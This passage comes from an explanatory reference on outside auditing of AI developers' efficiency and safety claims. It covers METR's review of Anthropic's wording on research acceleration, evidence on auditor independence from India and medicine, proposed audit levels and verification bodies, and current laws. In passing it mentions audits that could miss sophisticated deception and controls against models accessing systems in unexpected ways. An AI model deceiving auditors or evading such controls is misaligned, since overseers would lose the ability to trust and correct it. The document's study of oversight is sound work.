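The public wording was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But a reader of "not yet by a factor of 2" could easily have imagined 1.3x or 1.5x, and would not have guessed that Anthropic thought it might already have passed the threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration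 that was occurring."

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic may have chosen its words out of caution about an uncertain number, since it believed its estimate was probably too high. Even so, the effect was what one would expect given its incentives. It took an outsider with both versions to reveal this, because nothing in the public report was false.

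### From "not yet" to "met"

When METR published its assessment, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would release its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stood against its safety policy. Five days later, Anthropic briefly addressed where it stood against the policy in its prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors before a share sale.

In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) traces how Anthropic's wording changed. An earlier amendment to the prospectus said that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the amendment of 10 November, Anthropic said it had determined that it had met the threshold. It based this determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, Anthropic had said in the documentation for Claude Mythos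 5.2 that it did not think this model met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. They also had different readers. Investors can sue a company that hides a known risk in its prospectus, so Anthropic had a strong reason to say there that the threshold had been met as soon as it believed so.

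In three months, Anthropic's public position went from "not yet" to "met". The estimate had probably moved much less, from just under 2 in August to around 2 in November. A threshold turns a small change in an uncertain number into a yes or a no, and the company decides when to announce it. Anthropic also published the determination in the prospectus without the kind of analysis McCandlish had promised, so it doesn't help outsiders check METR's 1.9x or its 80%.

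### Google DeepMind's two answers

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speedup in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to the news site Decrypt. Google DeepMind attributed the unusually high score of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and investment.

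The following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. The News International reported the remark under a headline that credited AI with faster Gemini releases.

The answers may be less contradictory than they sound. More frequent releases don't require faster progress, since a company can release four small improvements a year instead of two large ones. The answers may also use different baselines. Suppose a company's models improved by 15 points last year. This year the remaining problems are harder, and the company would have gained only 10 points without AI, which added another five. Progress is no faster than last year, even though AI is responsible for a third of this year's gain.

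The same problem affects METR's figures for Anthropic, which compare current progress with past progress rather than with what Anthropic would have achieved this year without AI. If research is getting harder, the 1.9x figure could understate AI's contribution.

Kavukcuoglu may also have been talking about newer models than the October report covered, or may have been more enthusiastic in an interview than his company was in writing. To find out, a reviewer would need Google DeepMind's index scores for unreleased models, the dates its staff began using them, and interviews with the people who trained them. METR had all of these at Anthropic and still couldn't say with confidence how much of the progress was due to AI.

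## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Anthropic paid METR no fee, but it controlled what evidence METR could see and publish. In many industries, a company chooses and pays its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please the client. Researchers have measured how much such arrangements affect findings in industrial pollution and medicine.

### When factories stopped choosing their auditors

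*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants of this kind had hired private auditors to measure their pollution in three seasons each year and report it to the state regulator. The rules required audit teams to be recertified every two years, barred audit firms from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator ban auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors probably didn't take all the readings they reported.

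The researchers randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system, which ran for two years. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

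The engineers also visited a sample of plants under the old system, where 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. The new system cut the share of such false reports by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, presumably because they expected the regulator to see their true figures and penalize them.

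Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the improvement held when the researchers compared each firm's audits under one system with its audits under the other. The new system therefore didn't work just by replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The experiment can't show which part of the system mattered most, because every plant in the group got all the parts. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. A higher fee wouldn't stop a plant from secretly paying extra for a good report, and spot checks would be less effective if auditors still won clients by being lenient. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries.

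### How sponsored medical studies differ

Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, examined 75 papers on the effects of industry funding. Its review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, found that studies sponsored by the maker of a drug or device were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that it worked (95% interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 50% of the other studies reported that a product worked, about 64% of the sponsored studies would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

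The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on standard checks of method, and better on blinding (hiding who received which treatment), but their conclusions agreed with their own results less often. A weak comparison could produce this pattern, since a carefully run trial against a poor alternative can pass every standard check. An efficiency report can also pass such checks while measuring AI against an unusually slow baseline.

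These studies don't come from an experiment like Gujarat's. Companies may mostly fund trials of products that already look promising, so some of the difference may reflect better products. Cochrane still concludes that sponsorship itself leads to more favourable results, based on evidence it rates as moderate in quality.

Newer figures show the same pattern. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favoured the sponsor in 92% of 303 trials with only industry funding and in 80% of 106 trials with mixed funding. These rates may be so high partly because doctors cite successful trials more often than failed ones.

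### How far the evidence applies to AI

The medical evidence probably applies to AI efficiency reports more readily than the Gujarat remedy does. A developer that tests its own product has at least as much control as a drug company that sponsors a trial, and it can choose among more baselines and settings. Cochrane's ratio of 1.27 describes how often studies were favourable, not how much they exaggerated, so readers can't correct a reported speedup by dividing it by 1.27.

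Copying Gujarat's system would be harder. The engineers there usually repeated a measurement within a couple of weeks, using the same equipment and procedure. An auditor can rerun an AI benchmark in much the same way, but can't repeat last year's office work without AI to see how long it would have taken.

AI also has fewer auditors to assign. Gujarat had 42 audit firms for a few hundred plants in the first year. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimated that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on independent safety evaluation of the most advanced AI. Among non-profit evaluators, METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research had about 15 to 20.

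The biggest difference is that Gujarat's plants had to submit to an audit or risk closure, while AI developers mostly give evaluators access voluntarily. An evaluator paid from a neutral fund would still fear losing access unless the developer had to grant it.

Evaluators can also depend on others for computers and funding. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, studied 12 AI evaluation projects in Africa. Teams that designed their own tests but didn't control the computing, funding or model access they needed were at most partly independent. This is partly true by definition, because the researchers count an evaluator as independent only if it can keep working without a provider's permission. In practice, though, a team that relies on a developer's free credits can't repeat its test if the developer withdraws them.

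### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* sorts audits into four levels by how much an outsider can safely conclude from them. The levels apply to developers' claims about safety and security.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can use | What the audit can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | The model through its API, and some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
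| 2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals, test logs, and interviews with staff | Undisclosed systems and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Full access to models and records, with continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

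Brundage and colleagues call the costs loose estimates. They recommend level 1 for all developers of leading models and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026, they thought level 3 was very difficult at best and level 4 not yet feasible.

The levels would also suit efficiency reports. A level 1 auditor could rerun a coding benchmark and find that the product customers buy scores lower than advertised. A level 2 auditor could also see the company's unpublished results and find that it had tested 27 versions and announced the best. METR's work at Anthropic fell short of level 2 in one respect, because METR didn't have the unreleased models and so couldn't repeat the tests behind the scores.

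Payment rules also become stricter. At level 2, auditors must not depend too heavily on one client, and people must wait before moving between auditing and industry. At level 3, someone other than the audited company must fund the audit.

Brundage and colleagues list insurers, regulators, business customers and an industry-wide levy as possible sources of that money, without recommending one. They find insurers attractive because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. This works less well for efficiency claims, because when a tool saves 10% of working time instead of the advertised 50%, the loss falls on the customer and not on an insurer that covers accidents. Large customers would therefore be a more natural source of funds for checking time savings.

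Several of the paper's many authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that would get more work if auditing became normal. The paper's account of what each level of audit can miss is still useful, and it hardly promotes the cheaper audits.

### Companies pay but don't choose

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (November 2026) proposes the plan closest to Gujarat's. An independent verification organisation would be a licensed body that tests whether an AI system meets set requirements. Developers would pay compulsory fees into a fund, and a separate administrator would assign and pay the evaluator. A developer could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or the wrong qualifications, but couldn't pick a replacement.

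The plan cites credit ratings as a warning. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Investors relied on ratings that didn't reflect the risk of the mortgages behind the securities.

| | Gujarat experiment | Proposed system for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who assigns the auditor | The researchers, at random | A committee, by rotation or by choosing among qualified bids |
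| Who pays | A central pool, at a fixed rate | A compulsory fund, as the evaluator completes each stage |
| Who checks the auditor | Engineers repeat 20% of readings | An oversight body reviews random and high-stakes cases |
| What an accurate auditor gains | Higher pay, in the second year | A better chance of future assignments |

The committee would consider price only among bids that were technically good enough. This should prevent the price-cutting that left Gujarat's auditors with too little money to take their readings.

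The plan also deals with access, which the Gujarat experiment didn't need to. If a company refused to share something, an arbitrator would decide whether the evaluator needed it. The evaluator could also publish a finding of "insufficient evidence", so a company couldn't pass by withholding relevant records. If this system had applied to Anthropic, the company could still have protected trade secrets, but an outsider would have settled disputes over what METR could see.

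Each finding would apply only to a particular version of a system, used by particular people for a particular purpose, so a company couldn't present one team's time saving as typical of all its customers. Under the proposal, evaluators would also study effects on work and services, which would cover many efficiency claims. But verification would be compulsory only for risky uses, such as screening job applicants. An assistant that drafts emails probably wouldn't have to be verified, even if its advertised time saving were greatly exaggerated.

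Most of the necessary institutions don't exist yet, and nobody has tested the whole arrangement on AI companies. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic then set up such a programme with the consulting firm Accenture. This could give evaluators far more information than they have had, but the developer still chooses which evaluators get it.

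### Disclosure and plans made in advance

A company can make a test more credible while still choosing the evaluator. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations of AI, sets minimum conditions. According to Adan and colleagues, evaluators must have enough access, computing power and time to do the work properly, and must control the scope, methods and presentation of results. Brundage and colleagues add that evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and cannot be paid based on the result.

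Disclosing an evaluator's funding gives readers a reason to be careful, but they still don't know how far to adjust its numbers. Suppose an evaluator gets 60% of its income from a developer and reports that the developer's tool saves 30% of working time. A customer who knows about the income still can't tell whether the true saving is 30%, 25% or 10%.

Pre-registration limits the evaluator's choices instead, by having the evaluator record the question, the version of the system, the methods and the main measure before testing begins. The verification plan would require this, along with a documented reason for any later change. The final report would also have to separate the planned tests from anything the evaluator tried afterwards. In the invented week from the start of this reference, the team would have to decide beforehand whether to count checking time and which tasks to include, so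 it couldn't calculate all four speedups and then claim that 4x had been the main measure.

Reuel and colleagues include pre-registration in the framework behind *Evaluation Cards*, but their platform doesn't record it directly. It collects details from published documents and leaves decisions made before a test to separate registers. When several organisations had reported the same measurement, the results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases, which shows why it helps to fix those details in advance.

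Pre-registering one test, like a cryptographic proof of a score, doesn't reveal earlier private trials, so a company would have to register those as well. A badly chosen comparison, such as one with an unusually slow baseline, is just as misleading if the company announced it a year earlier.

Medicine offers a little evidence on how much publishing plans helps. In the study of highly cited trials, results favoured the sponsor in 89.3% of trials whose statistical plan was available and 87.7% of those whose plan wasn't, a difference that could easily be chance. Publishing a plan is therefore not enough to remove the sponsor's advantage. This doesn't show that pre-registration fails, because an available plan may not have been registered before the researchers saw the data.

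### Objections to outside audits

Cost is a weak objection to auditing the largest developers. A $1 million level 2 audit would equal about 0.01% of the nearly $10 billion Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026. But for a start-up with $3 million in annual revenue, even a level 1 audit would cost 10% to 20% of that revenue. The verification plan addresses this by basing fees on the size of the company and the complexity of the test. As a precedent, US drug companies have paid fees since 1992 to fund the government's review of their products. For a cheap office tool, though, a customer could learn more by timing its own staff than by waiting for a formal audit.

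Secrecy is harder to deal with. Developers worry that an auditor who works with several of them will leak one company's methods to another, and Anthropic used a similar argument to justify its redactions. Companies considering a merger face the same problem, so they often let a small team examine confidential records in a closed environment and keep that team out of decisions where it could misuse the information. AI auditors could work under the same rules, with penalties for leaks. The public would get a summary of the findings, while the company and the oversight body would get the full report. This would protect the secrets but leave the public relying on the auditor's judgement, which makes the choice of auditor even more important.

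The shortage of experts makes independence harder to achieve. Many of the people who understand advanced AI well enough to audit it have worked for the leading companies or know people there. A rule barring former employees from audits for two years would reduce conflicts of interest, but would also shrink an already small group. Licensing several specialists to work as a team would help, as would proficiency tests, including some that evaluators don't know are tests. Efficiency claims may suffer less from this shortage than safety claims do, because accountants, statisticians and workplace researchers already know how to measure costs and working time.

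Auditors can also become too close to a client by selling it other services, such as advice, because they could then lose that business as well as the audit fee if they write a harsh report. The verification plan would therefore ban evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate, much as US law restricts what financial auditors can sell to their audit clients.

An auditor with no financial ties may still want a particular answer. The plan cites a warning from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, that evaluators and AI company staff often share social circles and ideas about risk, which could create a "monoculture". When a result depends heavily on assumptions, as METR's did at Anthropic, evaluators can find good reasons to prefer the highest or lowest estimate, depending on whether they expect AI to transform research.

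The paper replies that evaluators should state their assumptions, show how each one affects the result and let others challenge them. Lawmakers rather than evaluators would decide which risks matter enough to require a test. These rules would expose some bias, but the paper acknowledges that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify than financial ones and need more research. A company or regulator could also hire two teams with opposite expectations and have them agree on the analysis before either sees the data. That would cost more, and the teams might still disagree at the end.

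### What the rules require

Current rules and proposals for outside audits are almost entirely about safety.

| Rule | Status | Outside check | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary, with six companies | Each company hires an auditor by 31 December 2026 | Model safety |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 | Licensed organisations would assess very large developers every six months | Catastrophic risks |
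| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in July 2026 | Large developers need an annual independent audit from 2028 | Catastrophic risks |
| California SB 813 | Enacted in September 2026 | The state can approve verification organisations, but nobody has to use one | Mainly safety and risk |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, but linked to the AI Act | Signatories need independent evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators | Serious safety and security risks |

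The six companies in the White House accord are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December, each company must also form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. It must have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by the same date.

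CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House as saying the controls are meant to stop models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways." Preventing such access has little to do with whether a model saves time or money. The companies also hire the auditors themselves, an arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat.

The FRONTIER AI Act would go further by requiring assessments from organisations licensed through the US Department of Commerce. It was still a bill in October 2026. Illinois already has a law that requires auditors to be competent and financially independent of the developer, but the audits don't start until 2028.

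Europe's code is voluntary, but a developer that signs and follows it is presumed to comply with the AI Act. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues noted that many developers had signed but that Meta and Chinese companies had not. The exception for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator could matter because there are so few evaluators.

Some efficiency figures fall within these rules because they affect safety. An auditor could reasonably examine Anthropic's statement that AI had "not yet" doubled the speed of its research, because the answer determines which safeguards its policy calls for. The rules don't require an auditor to examine an advertisement that promises customers a fourfold speedup. Safety auditors are therefore more likely to catch a figure that a developer has understated than one it has inflated to sell a product.

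### When an exaggerated claim breaks the law

Older laws on advertising and investment cover inflated efficiency claims used to sell AI, as they do for other products. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive advertising, and it expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. A company that advertises an 80% time saving should already have evidence for that figure, but it doesn't have to publish the evidence or show it to an auditor first.

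US securities law bans false statements to investors about facts that matter to their decisions, as well as accurate statements that mislead because of what they omit. Forecasts have more protection. A listed company that clearly labels a projection and warns about the specific things that could make it wrong is often safe from private lawsuits even if the forecast fails. So an investor would usually find it easier to challenge a claim that a tool saved $40 million last year than a prediction that it will save $40 million next year.

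In January 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled a case against Presto Automation, which sold restaurants an AI system for taking drive-through orders. Presto had claimed that the system eliminated the need for people to take orders, but the SEC found that the vast majority of orders needed human help. Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings, but agreed to an order against further violations. The SEC said it imposed no fine partly because of the company's cooperation and financial condition.

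Presto's claim was an efficiency report about labour, and the SEC could show that it was false. A claim that covered only restaurant staff would have been harder to challenge. Suppose a company says only that its restaurant staff no longer take orders, while call centre workers correct most of the orders. The statement is accurate, so the SEC would have to show that leaving out the call centre misled investors.

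The SEC can compel a company to hand over internal records, a power that METR didn't have at Anthropic. But the SEC generally investigates after a company has made its claim, when customers may already have bought the product and investors may have bought shares.
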